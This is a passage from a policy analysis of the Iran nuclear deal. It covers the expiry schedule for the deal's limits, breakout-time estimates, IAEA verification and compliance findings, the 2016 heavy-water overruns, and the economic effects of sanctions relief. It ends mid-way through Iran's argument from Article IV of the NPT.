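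### When each limit was due to end

Counted from Implementation Day in January 2016, the limits would have ended in stages:

| End of year | Date | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | January 2024 | Iran may make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, without rotors. From mid-2024 it may test up to 30 of each. |
| 10 | January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges ends. Iran may make complete IR-6s and IR-8s at the same rate and work on other enrichment methods, such as lasers. |
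| 15 | January 2031 | The limits on enrichment level, stockpile and location end, as do the bans on reprocessing, uranium metal and new heavy-water reactors. |
| 20 | January 2036 | The IAEA's surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows ends. |
| 25 | January 2041 | The IAEA's monitoring of uranium ore concentrate ends. |

Most of the remaining sanctions and the Security Council's involvement followed a separate schedule, counted from Adoption Day. Under that schedule, the Council was to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear program on 18 October 2025, three months before the centrifuge cap expired.

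A few duties had no end date: the ban on work useful for designing a bomb, the export of Arak's spent fuel, early notice of new nuclear plants, and the Additional Protocol. Iran promised to apply the protocol provisionally and, after eight years at most, to "seek" ratification from a parliament that could refuse. The protocol was therefore less secure than "permanent" suggests, though both the White House and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016) used that word. Iran's commitment not to reprocess spent fuel had already weakened during the drafting. The April fact sheet said Iran had agreed to it "indefinitely", but the July text bans reprocessing for 15 years and adds only that Iran "does not intend" to do it later.

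For the years after 2026, the public text referred to an enrichment plan that Iran would give to the IAEA. The parties kept the plan confidential until the Associated Press obtained it in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security had also seen it and published its sections. Between years 11 and 13, Iran would replace the IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines and add one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s. The Institute calculated that capacity would grow from about 5,000 SWU a year to about 14,600. It reduced the official 12-month breakout time in proportion, to four months. The worked example above gives a little over three months.

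This contradicted a claim made in the deal's favour. The Arms Control Association had written in *Understanding Breakout Calculations* that the limits for years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall capacity the same, but the plan nearly tripled it. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, saw no conflict with the administration's own promise. He said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says* that it had been "very clear" that the one-year minimum applied to ten years. The State Department replied, according to CBS News, that breakout time "does not go off a cliff" in year 11, because the 300 kg limit would still keep it longer until year 15. The example supports that point, since a large stock of low-enriched gas would shorten breakout time much further, but the decline was still steep.

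### Whether the limits only delayed Iran

Obama gave the critics their best quotation in an April 2015 interview with NPR, when he said the more relevant fear was that in years 13 to 15 Iran would have advanced centrifuges and breakout times would have "shrunk almost down to zero". The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment* reported that the State Department soon tried to take this back. Independent estimates for year 15 were fairly close to Obama's. Some contributors to the Belfer Center's guide expected breakout time to return to two or three months, and others expected a few weeks.

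The critics concluded that the powers had lifted sanctions in exchange for a pause, during which Iran would keep its plants and engineers and perfect better centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, which favored strict enforcement over ending the deal, thought the planned expansion would raise the risk of war, possibly as early as year 9. The objection to a temporary deal came up again in the 2026 talks. Vice President Vance reportedly suggested a 20-year suspension of Iran's nuclear activity, but Trump rejected it and said he wanted the arrangement to be "everlasting", according to the Washington Examiner's *Whose Iran nuclear deal is better, Trump's or Obama's?* (2026).

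The critics are right about the arithmetic. Iran intended to reach 100,000 SWU a year, roughly what the reactor at Bushehr requires, once the restrictions allowed it, so it could get there without violating the deal. A plant of that size could make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, with no enriched stockpile, in about 18 days.

The deal's defenders answered that other rules would outlast the limits. The White House stressed that Iran would still be bound by the NPT and its inspections, and that monitoring of its uranium supply would continue for another decade. Obama added that a later president would know far more about the programme and would have all the options he had, including force. He also pointed out that breakout time was already down to two or three months, and that without a deal Iran could have installed more and better centrifuges straight away.

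That last argument is the strongest, because it compares the deal with what was likely to happen otherwise. The inspection argument is true but addresses a different concern. Inspectors can report that Iran has started enriching to weapons grade, but they cannot slow the enrichment, which was the purpose of the caps. With a year's warning, governments could confirm the finding, argue about it, restore sanctions and still have months left to decide whether to use force. With 18 days, they would not have had time to finish the deal's dispute procedure, which allowed up to 35 days before a complaint went to the Security Council.

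Obama thought the extra years were worth having whether or not Iran had changed by then, telling NPR, "Maybe they've changed, maybe they haven't."

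## How compliance was verified and what the inspectors found

To give governments the promised year of warning, the IAEA had to confirm that Iran's declared plants stayed within the limits and look for plants that Iran had not declared. Between January 2016 and May 2018, it did the first with few gaps. How well it did the second is much harder to judge, and most disputes about the inspections concern that search.

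### Watching the whole fuel chain

Under ordinary safeguards, the full accounting rules apply only to uranium pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. They do not cover ore concentrate (the powder that mills produce from mined ore) or centrifuge parts, which are not nuclear material. Annex I of the deal extended monitoring to both.

| Stage | What inspectors could check | Duration |
|---|---|---|
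| Mines and mills | Output and stocks of ore concentrate, and that all of it went to the conversion plant at Esfahan | 25 years |
| Conversion into gas | The nuclear material at Esfahan, under the ordinary safeguards agreement | As long as Iran stays in the NPT |
| Enrichment at Natanz | Every part of the plant, daily on request | 15 years |
| Fordow | That the site held no nuclear material, daily on request | 15 years |
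| Centrifuge workshops | Every rotor tube and bellows, and the machines that make them | 20 years |
| Stored centrifuges | That machines left storage only to replace broken ones | 15 years |
| Imports | Nuclear goods at the place where Iran meant to use them | 10 years for the purchasing channel |

At Natanz the IAEA fitted monitors to the pipes to measure the enrichment level continuously. Each monitor counted gamma rays from uranium-235 and used the gas's pressure and temperature to calculate the total amount of uranium. Inspectors could therefore learn that the level had risen without waiting for a laboratory to analyse a sample. Electronic seals showed whether anyone had opened a container or moved a machine. According to the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (2024), a guide whose assessments date from 2015, the data went only to the inspectors' office at the site because Iran did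 not allow direct transmission to Vienna. The system therefore depended on having inspectors in the country. Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors, generally from states with which it had diplomatic relations, which ruled out Americans.

In the workshops, inspectors counted the rotor tubes and bellows, the centrifuge parts that are hardest to make. Bellows are flexible joints that connect the tubes in some models. Iran supplied an inventory, and the inspectors numbered the items and monitored the machines that shape the tubes from metal or wind them from carbon fibre.

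Iran could import listed goods only through the procurement channel. When a company wanted to sell Iran such goods, its government submitted a proposal with a certificate, signed by the Iranian authorities, stating where and how Iran would use them. A working group of the six powers and Iran then had 30 working days to decide whether to recommend the sale to the Security Council. A single objection blocked the sale unless two members referred it to the Joint Commission, which could approve it only by consensus. The channel could not prevent smuggling, but any purchase of listed goods outside it was a violation, whatever Iran wanted them for.

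Because inspectors watched the whole supply chain, a secret enrichment plant would have needed its own supply of everything. On the figures used earlier for breakout time, making one bomb's worth of material within a year takes about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium and about 1,300 IR-2m centrifuges. Iran would have had to mine or smuggle that uranium, build or smuggle those centrifuges, and convert the uranium to gas and, later, to metal in secret plants. If inspectors had watched only Natanz and Fordow, Iran would have had to hide only the last few steps. It could have taken ore concentrate before it reached Esfahan, turned it into gas at a small hidden plant and enriched it in centrifuges from its own workshops.

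Each extra step is another chance of exposure. Suppose, for illustration, that Iran had a 70 per cent chance of hiding each of four secret facilities. If those chances were independent, it would have kept all four hidden only 24 per cent of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a government good at hiding one plant is probably good at hiding the next. The Belfer Center thought a complete secret chain possible but very unlikely, as long as American and allied intelligence kept looking. Western agencies had found both Natanz and Fordow before Iran installed any centrifuges there.

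The starting inventory was the weakest point of verification. Inspectors could follow every centrifuge that Iran declared, but they could not be sure that it had declared them all. Iran's missile programme used the same winding machines, high-strength steel and carbon fibre as centrifuge production, and Iran did not have to declare equipment used for missiles. A cap on AI chips would probably start with the same difficulty.

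### The Additional Protocol and the 24-day procedure

From Implementation Day, Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally, pending ratification. It now also had to declare fuel-cycle research that involved no nuclear material and the places where it made enrichment equipment. The IAEA compares such declarations with its own findings and with outside information. If they are consistent, it can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, but it never drew that conclusion for Iran.

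The protocol also gave inspectors their normal way into undeclared places. But if Iran said that it was unable to let them in, it had only to make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, and the protocol set no deadline for settling the argument. The negotiators therefore added a procedure with dates, to last 15 years:

1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about a place and asks for an explanation. This stage has no time limit.
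2. If the explanation does not satisfy it, the IAEA requests access in writing and gives its reasons. The clock starts here.
3. Iran and the IAEA have 14 days to arrange a visit or agree on another way to settle the matter.
4. If they fail, the Joint Commission has seven days to advise on "the necessary means", by consensus or by the votes of five of its eight members.
5. Iran has three days to carry out the decision.

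The total is 24 days from the written request, and longer from the first suspicion. NIAC's *Verification Under the Iran Deal* pointed out that Iran, China and Russia together could not block a visit, because the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the EU had the five votes required. After the United States left in 2018, the remaining four could not reach five without China or Russia.

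The deal's wording is softer than NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, suggested when it described the Commission's decisions as binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) noted that the Commission would only "advise" on the means and that the IAEA, which was not a party to the deal, would act on its own legal authority. Iran could also have argued over whether "necessary means" had to include a visit. The pressure would have come from the next stage, since a refusal could start the dispute procedure that led back to UN sanctions. Iran did not face that choice before May 2018. The IAEA reported that the protocol alone had given it access to every place it needed to visit.

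### The record from January 2016 to May 2018

The IAEA reported on the deal every quarter. Iran's ambassador to the agency said it had issued eleven reports by late May 2018, ten of them quarterly, and that all had confirmed Iran's compliance, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Report Reaffirms Iran’s Compliance with JCPOA* (2018). He had an obvious interest in saying so. The reports support him on enrichment, but he did not mention two small overruns of the heavy water limit.

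The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018), the last quarterly report before the American withdrawal, is typical. Iran had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at Natanz and had not enriched uranium above 3.67 per cent. It held 109.5 kg of low-enriched uranium, below the limit of 202.8 kg. Fordow contained no nuclear material. Iran had taken 20 centrifuges out of storage to replace broken ones, and inspectors had sampled and tested the carbon fibre it used for new rotors.

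Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, said in a speech reproduced in The Iran Primer's *IAEA Director General on Iran Nuclear Deal* that inspectors spent about 3,000 days a year in Iran, twice as many as in 2013, and had placed some 2,000 seals. In March 2018 he told reporters that cameras in Iran supplied about half of the surveillance images the IAEA collected worldwide. By then inspectors had made more than 60 short-notice visits under the protocol and entered more than 190 buildings, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation*. The protocol and the deal's extra checks cost €9.2 million a year.

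The U.S. Intelligence Community also judged, in effect, that Iran was complying. In its February 2018 annual threat assessment, it wrote that Iran's implementation of the deal had lengthened breakout time from a few months to about a year, provided that Iran kept to the main provisions. It added that the deal had made Iran's nuclear activities more transparent, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2018). The assessment came from Trump's director of national intelligence three months before Trump withdrew from the deal.

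Amano said that Iran was "implementing its nuclear-related commitments", but that judging compliance was up to the parties. The parties also decided how to count nuclear material. The figure of 109.5 kg, for example, depended on Joint Commission decisions about which material to include, and the Commission did not release those decisions until December 2016 and January 2017. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* welcomed their release but complained that the IAEA still published too little for outsiders to check its work. Amano replied to such complaints that the earlier, fuller reports had covered activities that the Security Council prohibited at the time, and that the new resolutions called for less detail. His reply explains the change, but outside analysts still had less information than before the deal.

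The record has some minor blemishes. In January 2018 Iran told the IAEA it had decided to build nuclear propulsion for ships at some future date. The agency asked for details but had received no answer by its February report. In June, after the withdrawal, Amano said the IAEA had again visited every place it needed to, but he asked for "timely and proactive cooperation" in arranging access. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Confirms Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA* took this request as a sign that Iran could have been quicker.

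### The two heavy-water overruns

Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, as Arak's original design did. Iran's production plant could make about 20 tonnes a year. At that rate, with its stock already near the 130-tonne ceiling, Iran had to export more than a tonne and a half each month to stay within the limit.

Iran exceeded the heavy-water limit twice in 2016. On 17 February inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes, and a week later Iran shipped out 20 tonnes. Rudaw quoted a US official as saying that Iran had "made no effort to hide" what it was doing. FDD's *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran’s Heavy Water* (2016) objected that the IAEA had reported the matter as settled while stating in a footnote that it had yet to verify the quantity shipped. That criticism of the wording is fair, but the excerpts published by USIP show that inspectors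 had measured and sealed those 20 tonnes on 13 and 14 February, before the shipment.

The second overrun was smaller but caused more friction. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records a stock of 130.0 tonnes on 25 October. Amano raised his concern with Ali Akbar Salehi on 2 November, but by 8 November the stock had reached 130.1 tonnes. Iran offered to export five tonnes, then another six. Inspectors sealed the 11 tonnes, Iran shipped them on 19 November, and the IAEA verified the quantity at its destination on 6 December.

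Iran shipped the 11 tonnes of heavy water to Oman, which was not the buyer. *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Confirms Iran Shipped Sensitive Material Abroad* (Murphey, 2016) reports that the United States and its allies insisted the water still had to go to a foreign buyer. The Institute for Science and International Security went further and counted the 11 tonnes as Iran's, which put the total at 135.2 tonnes, still over the limit. The wording of Annex I made this argument possible. It says that Iran will make heavy water beyond its "needs" available for export and deliver it to the buyer, but it only estimates those needs at 130 tonnes and does not say how soon Iran must find a buyer.

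The overruns had little military importance, because they came to less than one per cent of the ceiling and Iran had no working heavy-water reactor. But they showed that Iran was willing to go up to a limit and then past it, even after a personal warning from Amano. They also showed that inspectors could detect an excess of a tenth of a tonne and get it corrected within a month, without a formal dispute.

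### Military sites and the delay before a visit

The deal's access procedure covers any location where the IAEA suspects undeclared material or work, with no exemption for places that Iran calls military. Alterman, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, said that the deal denied inspectors all access to such places, but the text requires only that requests not be "aimed at interfering with Iranian military or other national security activities". Amano said that his inspectors did not care whether a place was civilian or military, and that they went wherever they had signs of nuclear material, equipment or expertise. But he would not reveal which places they had visited, citing confidentiality, so the public could not tell whether they had entered a military site after January 2016.

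The length of the procedure is a better objection. The Bipartisan Policy Center calculated that a dispute over access could take between 24 and 54 days, which would give Iran time to clean up a site. Whether that would work depends on what Iran was hiding, and the Belfer Center gives an example of each outcome. In 2003 Iran had more than six months to clean the Kalaye Electric Company, a centrifuge workshop, before it let inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. In 2004 Iran bulldozed Lavisan-Shian, a suspected weapons research site, and put a garden and a playground there before inspectors arrived. They found no trace of nuclear activity.

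Twenty-four days was short enough for inspectors to catch an enrichment plant, which nobody can dismantle and decontaminate in that time, but too long for them to catch computer modelling, tests with conventional explosives or the spinning of a few empty centrifuges. This made Section T of Annex I, which banned work useful for designing a bomb, the hardest part of the deal to check. Section T does not mention verification. Amano said the IAEA had clear authority there and used the protocol's tools, but those tools work best on nuclear material. Iran could probably have hidden some design work for years, but a bomb also requires nuclear material, where inspection was strongest.

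### Past weapons work and the archive

Before any sanctions relief, Iran had to complete a "roadmap" of meetings, written answers and visits on its suspected weapons work, but it did not have to admit anything. The Belfer Center predicted in 2015 that Iran would keep to the letter of the roadmap and go on denying the work, which is roughly what happened. In September 2015 Amano visited Parchin, a military complex that his inspectors had long asked to see. In his final assessment that December, he concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that these had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some skills. The IAEA had no credible evidence of such work after 2009.

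The Board then closed the file because Iran had completed the agreed steps, and the assessment itself contradicted Iran's denials. The decision is therefore weak evidence about Iran's honesty, and it does not show whether Iran kept to limits that had not yet taken effect. Critics saw the closure as a reward for lying, and it did remove the IAEA's main means of pressing for better answers.

On 30 April 2018, eight days before the American withdrawal, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented an archive that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse in January. It held tens of thousands of pages and files on the weapons programme Iran had run until 2003. Iran dismissed it as a fabrication. According to Al-Monitor (2020), the US State Department's arms control compliance reports of 2019 and 2020 relied on the archive to suggest that Iran might be violating the Non-Proliferation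 Treaty.

The archive is strong evidence that Iran's answers in 2015 were false, since Iran was denying the programme while storing its records. Critics could reasonably call that a breach of the deal's promise of good faith. But nothing Netanyahu presented showed Iran exceeding a nuclear limit after January 2016.

The archive had more effect through the inspections that followed. Later in 2018 Netanyahu named a second warehouse, at Turquzabad near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. In January 2020 they asked to visit two more places. Iran refused until that August, which shows how much the protocol's lack of a deadline could matter. Samples from both places also contained uranium particles.

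Iran cut back much of the inspectors' access from 2021, but the dispute continued. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Turquzabad, Lavisan-Shian and a third site had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. In June the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

Most of this concerns conduct long before the deal. Turquzabad is the exception, because the IAEA concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there from 2009 until 2018. For more than two years, Iran therefore stayed within its enrichment limits while its declarations to the inspectors were incomplete. There is no sign that it enriched uranium at the warehouse, and old material in storage did not shorten the breakout time. But Amano had said in November 2017 that his inspectors could detect undeclared material "in a timely manner",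 and they took their first samples at Turquzabad only after Israel had publicly named the site and Iran had emptied it.

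## What sanctions relief gave Iran and what it withheld

In exchange for Iran accepting the limits and inspections, foreign governments mostly removed legal obstacles to buying its oil, paying for it and investing in the country. They gave Iran little money of their own, so the size of its gain depended on what private companies did. Oil buyers returned within months, but most large banks stayed away, partly because the United States had kept many of its sanctions and could restore the others at short notice.

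### Which sanctions ended

Besides its secondary sanctions on foreigners, the United States has primary sanctions, which bar Americans, US companies and anyone on US soil from nearly all dealings with Iran. The JCPOA lifted the nuclear-related secondary sanctions but left the primary ones almost unchanged.

| Sanctions | What changed on 16 January 2016 | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | The earlier resolutions lapsed | Security Council control of major arms sales for up to five years, and a call to refrain from work on nuclear-capable missiles for up to eight |
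| European Union | The embargo on oil and gas ended, as did most restrictions on banking, insurance and shipping | Bans on selling arms and missile technology, and measures against people accused of human rights abuses |
| US secondary, nuclear | The president waived the main laws, revoked four executive orders and part of a fifth, and took banks and oil companies off the blacklist | Penalties for dealing with anyone still on the blacklist |
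| US primary | Licences became available for airliners, for foreign subsidiaries of US companies, and for imports of Iranian carpets and food | The general ban on trade and investment |
| US, over terrorism, missiles and human rights | Nothing | All of them, including those on the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large business interests |

The three sources of relief differed in legal form. The Security Council ended its earlier resolutions, subject to the snapback procedure. The EU repealed the regulation that bound European companies but only suspended the political decision behind it until October 2023. President Obama could revoke executive orders, but Congress had written the most important U.S. sanctions into law, and he could only waive those for a fixed period. The waivers generally lasted 120 or 180 days, according to the U.S. Departments of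 the Treasury and State's *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016), and the Secretary of State then had to renew them. By October 2023 the administration was to ask Congress to repeal the laws, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the deal did not require Congress to agree.

### Who carried the risk

Iran had to act first, so the United States and the EU prepared the sanctions relief in advance. On 18 October 2015 the United States issued waivers and the EU adopted a repeal, both to take effect only on Implementation Day. All the relief took effect on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA reported on Iran's work and the US Secretary of State confirmed the finding.

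Until then Iran carried most of the risk. Its uranium had left the country while its money was still frozen abroad. If Washington had refused to confirm the IAEA's finding, Iran would have weakened its bargaining position without getting sanctions relief. But this exposure lasted only about three months, and Iran's spare centrifuges were stored at Natanz rather than destroyed.

The risk then shifted to the powers, because nobody could take back the funds once Iran had spent them. The powers had to trust Iran not to collect the money and then resume its old programme, while Iran had to trust the United States to renew the waivers several times a year.

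The interim deal of 2013 had exposed each side to much less risk at a time because it released Iran's money monthly. Each instalment included $700 million in oil money and $65 million in tuition fees for Iranian students abroad, which went straight to their universities. If one side cheated, the other stood to lose little more than a month's performance. At that rate, the two years of the freeze would have released about $17 billion in oil money. In his analysis for the Washington Institute, Nephew adds that the payment channel for humanitarian trade gave Washington an effective veto over who got paid and from which accounts. He contrasts this with the US-Iranian memorandum of June 2026, which allowed Iran to spend billions of dollars in restricted funds on any recipient it chose. He suggests that the next agreement use an escrow account to release oil money monthly for as long as ships can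 pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz.

Granting sanctions relief in instalments works better for releasing frozen cash than for opening trade. A refinery can buy oil a month at a time, but a carmaker needs years of legal access to justify building a factory. Iran wanted cash and investment, and the monthly instalments of 2013 could not have provided the investment.

### What Iran gained

The best figures come from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) regular review of the economy, *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018). Iran's financial year ends on 20 March, so the sanctions ended about two months before the close of 2015/16. The last column contains estimates that the IMF made shortly before the year it covers ended.

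| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth (per cent) | −1.6 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Growth of the oil sector (per cent) | 7.2 | 61.6 | 5.2 |
| Growth of the rest of the economy (per cent) | −3.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Crude oil exports (million barrels a day) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Oil and gas export earnings ($ billion) | 26.9 | 49.8 | 63.7 |
| Unemployment (per cent) | 11.0 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
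| Official foreign reserves ($ billion) | 128.4 | 120.7 | 111.7 |

Growth in 2016/17 was very fast, but most of it came from reopening oil wells. The rest of the economy, where most Iranians work, grew by about 3 per cent, and unemployment rose. The Congressional Research Service reports steadier growth of about 7 per cent in each year. Its figure for the first year is close to the IMF's forecast. The IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2016 Article IV Consultation* (2017) had forecast 6.6 per cent, but later data nearly doubled that figure. The recovery started from a low base. In 2015 the US Treasury secretary, Jacob Lew, estimated that sanctions had left Iran's economy 15 to 20 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

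Iran also returned to a much worse oil market. By 2017/18 it was exporting 2.5 million barrels a day, as it had in 2011, but it earned about $64 billion from oil and gas together, compared with $120 billion from oil alone in 2011. The IMF estimated that Iran had lost $185 billion in revenue to sanctions and $166 billion to the fall in prices since September 2014. A nuclear deal could not have recovered the losses from lower prices, but ordinary Iranians had little reason to separate the two when they judged what the deal had done for them.

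Estimates of how much frozen money Iran recovered differ because they measure different things. The Congressional Research Service puts Iran's holdings in foreign banks at about $115 billion when the sanctions ended. Iran owed about $60 billion of that, including $20 billion to China, so roughly $55 billion was free to spend. The IMF counted about $30 billion in blocked assets and oil receipts released by early 2017. Iranian officials said in February 2016 that they had access to all the funds but were keeping most of them abroad to pay for imports. Iran's reserves fell by only about $8 billion in the first full year, which fits that account. An estimate of the new spending the deal made possible should therefore start from $30 billion to $55 billion, not from $115 billion.

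Airliners were the most visible purchase and the main exception to the American trade ban. Airbus also needed US licences, because American export rules cover foreign goods with 10 per cent or more US-controlled content. In December 2016 Iran Air ordered 80 aircraft from Boeing and 100 from Airbus. When the United States left the deal 17 months later, Airbus had delivered three and Boeing none. Under the licences' conditions, Washington could stop licensing sales if Iran passed an aircraft to a blacklisted company.

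Other foreign companies announced projects. Renault planned a plant to build 150,000 cars a year, Peugeot invested another $400 million, and the Swedish company Scania set up a factory to supply 1,350 buses. The IMF found in 2018 that such investment was arriving more slowly than expected. American companies gained almost nothing. US exports to Iran fell from $281 million in 2015 to $137 million in 2017, while imports from Iran rose from $10 million to $63 million.

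### Why the banks stayed away

To pay someone abroad, a bank normally uses an account at a foreign partner, called a correspondent bank. Iranian banks had 26 such partners in 2015 and about 238 a year later, by which time they had also rejoined SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange payments. But 238 was only half the 2006 number, and the new partners were small and medium-sized banks, according to the IMF. Large projects need loans from large banks, and most of those banks refused to lend.

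The main difficulty was making payments in dollars. Traders usually price oil in dollars, and when two foreign banks settle a dollar payment, the money normally passes through a bank in the United States. This step, called clearing, brings the payment under U.S. law, and the U.S. Departments of the Treasury and State continued to prohibit it for transactions involving Iran. A French bank could lawfully finance an Iranian factory in euros, but it would break U.S. law if it sent a dollar payment for the same factory through New York. The deal did allow foreigners to supply Iran's government with dollar banknotes, but these were of little use for large purchases such as a refinery.

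Banks also had to know who their customers were, because a foreign bank could still lose access to the American market if it did significant business with the Revolutionary Guards or others on the blacklist. A footnote in Annex II protects a foreign bank that deals with a permitted Iranian bank, even if the Iranian bank has blacklisted clients, as long as the foreign bank takes no part in their transactions. But the foreign bank still had to find out who was behind each company, and the IMF cited unclear ownership as one reason for the banks' reluctance, along with weak controls on money laundering and the poor condition of Iran's own banks. Some global banks had already paid large penalties over Iranian transactions. For a bank with a big American business, the fees it could earn in Iran were not worth the risk, so it refused even lawful business, a practice known as over-compliance.

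Obama administration officials met European banks to reassure them about resuming business with Iran, and in October 2016 the Treasury said explicitly that foreign banks could pay Iran from dollars they already held. Earlier that year Lew had suggested that the administration might license foreign clearing houses to obtain dollars for trade with Iran, but it left office without doing so. Officials' assurances could not help much anyway, because they would not bind the next administration.

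Investors had good reason to expect a reversal of sanctions relief. The shortest waiver lasted only 120 days, while a car plant takes years to repay its cost. In December 2016 a ten-year extension of the Iran Sanctions Act became law, which kept the waived penalties available. In January 2018 Trump renewed the waivers but said he would not renew them again unless Congress and the European allies fixed what he saw as the deal's weaknesses.

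Iran's own economy would have deterred some lenders even without sanctions. By mid-2017 about 11 per cent of bank loans were not being repaid on time, and the banking system was running at a loss. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the missing investment was due to the remaining sanctions, although they do explain why banks turned away legal, profitable business.

### Iran's charge of bad faith

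Iranian officials argued that the United States was breaking the spirit of the deal, and that paragraph 24 obliged it to remove any restriction that kept Iran from the full benefits of relief. The Obama administration maintained that it had lifted every sanction on the agreed list and that the deal did not require it to open dollar clearing.

The Americans had the better reading of paragraph 24 of the deal, which lets Iran raise any other "nuclear-related" sanction that blocks the agreed relief. The ban on dollar clearing is part of the general trade embargo, not a nuclear-related sanction, and Annex II explicitly keeps Americans barred from most dealings with Iran. Iran's negotiators had accepted a deal without access to the dollar, even if they underestimated the consequences.

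Iran had a stronger case under other paragraphs, but mainly against Trump. The United States had promised "best efforts in good faith" to prevent interference with Iran's benefit from the listed relief. It had also promised to avoid policies specifically intended to harm the normalisation of trade, and to have senior officials support the deal publicly. Obama's officials encouraged European banks to do business with Iran, so it is hard to argue that they were undermining the deal. Trump kept to the schedule by renewing the waivers until 2018, but his repeated threats to end them discouraged the trade they allowed. Whether that was a breach depends on whether he specifically intended to damage trade or only wanted a better deal, and the agreement gave Iran no practical way to prove that he intended the damage.

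### Whether the money paid for missiles and militias

Trump and other critics made the opposite complaint, that relief had given Iran too much and that Iran had spent the money on missiles and armed groups abroad. By all accounts, Iran's regional influence did grow after early 2016. US intelligence directors testified in 2018 that Iran was fielding increasingly lethal weapons.

The most specific evidence concerns $1.7 billion that was not part of the deal. Before the 1979 revolution, Iran had paid for American weapons that it never received. On 17 January 2016, the day after the sanctions ended, the United States announced that it would return the remaining $400 million with $1.3 billion in interest. It paid in other currencies through the Dutch and Swiss central banks because its own rules barred sending dollars to Iranian banks. According to the Congressional Research Service, Iran reportedly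 used most of this money to increase its 2017 defence budget, but the Service could not tell how much, if any, supported activity abroad.

Iran had also built missiles and armed its allies under the strictest sanctions, which weakens the critics' case. It makes much of the weaponry itself, so a shortage of foreign currency never constrained it much. Relief also added less to the government's budget than the export figures suggest. In the IMF's data, the central government's oil revenue fell from 6.0 per cent of GDP in 2015/16 to 5.8 per cent the next year and 5.4 per cent the year after, although these figures exclude oil money paid into a separate development fund.

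None of this rules out that relief helped pay for Iran's military. A government that earns more from oil can spend more on its army even if none of the extra spending can be traced to oil revenue. The critics are probably right that some of the gain went to the military, but they have not shown that Iran's allies would have been noticeably weaker without it. The deal also left the United States free to penalise missile and terrorism financing, which it continued to do after 2016. Those sanctions were one reason banks avoided Iran's civilian economy, so Washington could not tighten them without also reducing the relief it had promised.

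### How quickly each side could go back

Each side gave up some things that it could recover quickly and others that it could not.

Iran's enriched uranium was the hardest to recover. On the same assumptions as the breakout calculations above, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent takes about 4.7 SWU. Rebuilding the old stockpile of some 10,000 kg of gas would have taken the 5,060 permitted centrifuges nearly seven years, or about three and a half years with the 9,900 that Iran had been running before. But one bomb takes only about 980 kg of such gas as feed. Starting from the permitted 300 kg, the 5,060 centrifuges could have made the rest in under six months, then enriched all of it to weapons grade in another four and a half months.

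Iran could have reinstalled its stored centrifuges sooner than it could have built new ones. At its fastest past rate, about 6,000 machines a year, Iran would have needed more than two years to reinstall all 13,000, though finished machines should go in faster. The Arak reactor would have needed a new core vessel. Iran did not give up its scientists' knowledge under the deal, and Hinderstein (2025) argues in *Five Lessons for the Current Iran Nuclear Talks* that this knowledge would outlast even the complete dismantlement of their plants, by as much as a generation.

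The United States could reverse its side of the deal simply by letting its sanctions waivers expire. The waiver that protected buyers of Iranian oil was due to run out on 12 May 2018, and the others two months later. After Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May, his officials had at most 180 days, until 4 November, to restore all the sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's sanctions guide, *Iran*.

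Iran's economy suffered before the sanctions legally returned. The rial traded at about 36,000 to the dollar on the open market in 2016/17. By mid-April 2018, with every waiver still in force, it had fallen to about 60,000 because people expected Trump to let the waivers lapse.

The powers could not recover the released funds or the proceeds of more than two years of oil sales. This is the best argument for the instalments of 2013, and it supports Trump's complaint that the deal paid out too much at the start. But future trade was worth more to Iran than the released cash, and it depended on the next waiver. Trade was also slow to build up. A year after the sanctions ended, Iranian banks had regained only half of the foreign partners they had in 2006. A president could therefore end the relief with one decision, but a successor who renewed the waivers could not count on the banks to return.

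## How Tehran presented the limits as respecting a right to enrich

Sanctions relief gave Iran a reason to accept limits, but its leaders also had to show that they had not given up enrichment, which they had defended for over a decade as a national right. After the interim deal of 2013, and again in 2016, they told Iranians that the six powers had recognised that right. The United States said that no such right existed. Both governments could describe the same texts in these ways because the drafters had avoided the question.

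### What Article IV grants

Iran's argument from the NPT has four steps:

1. Article IV protects every member's right to "develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes".
2. Producing nuclear energy takes fuel, so the right includes enriching uranium to make it.
3. Members hold the right "without discrimination", so Iran may do what Germany and Japan do.
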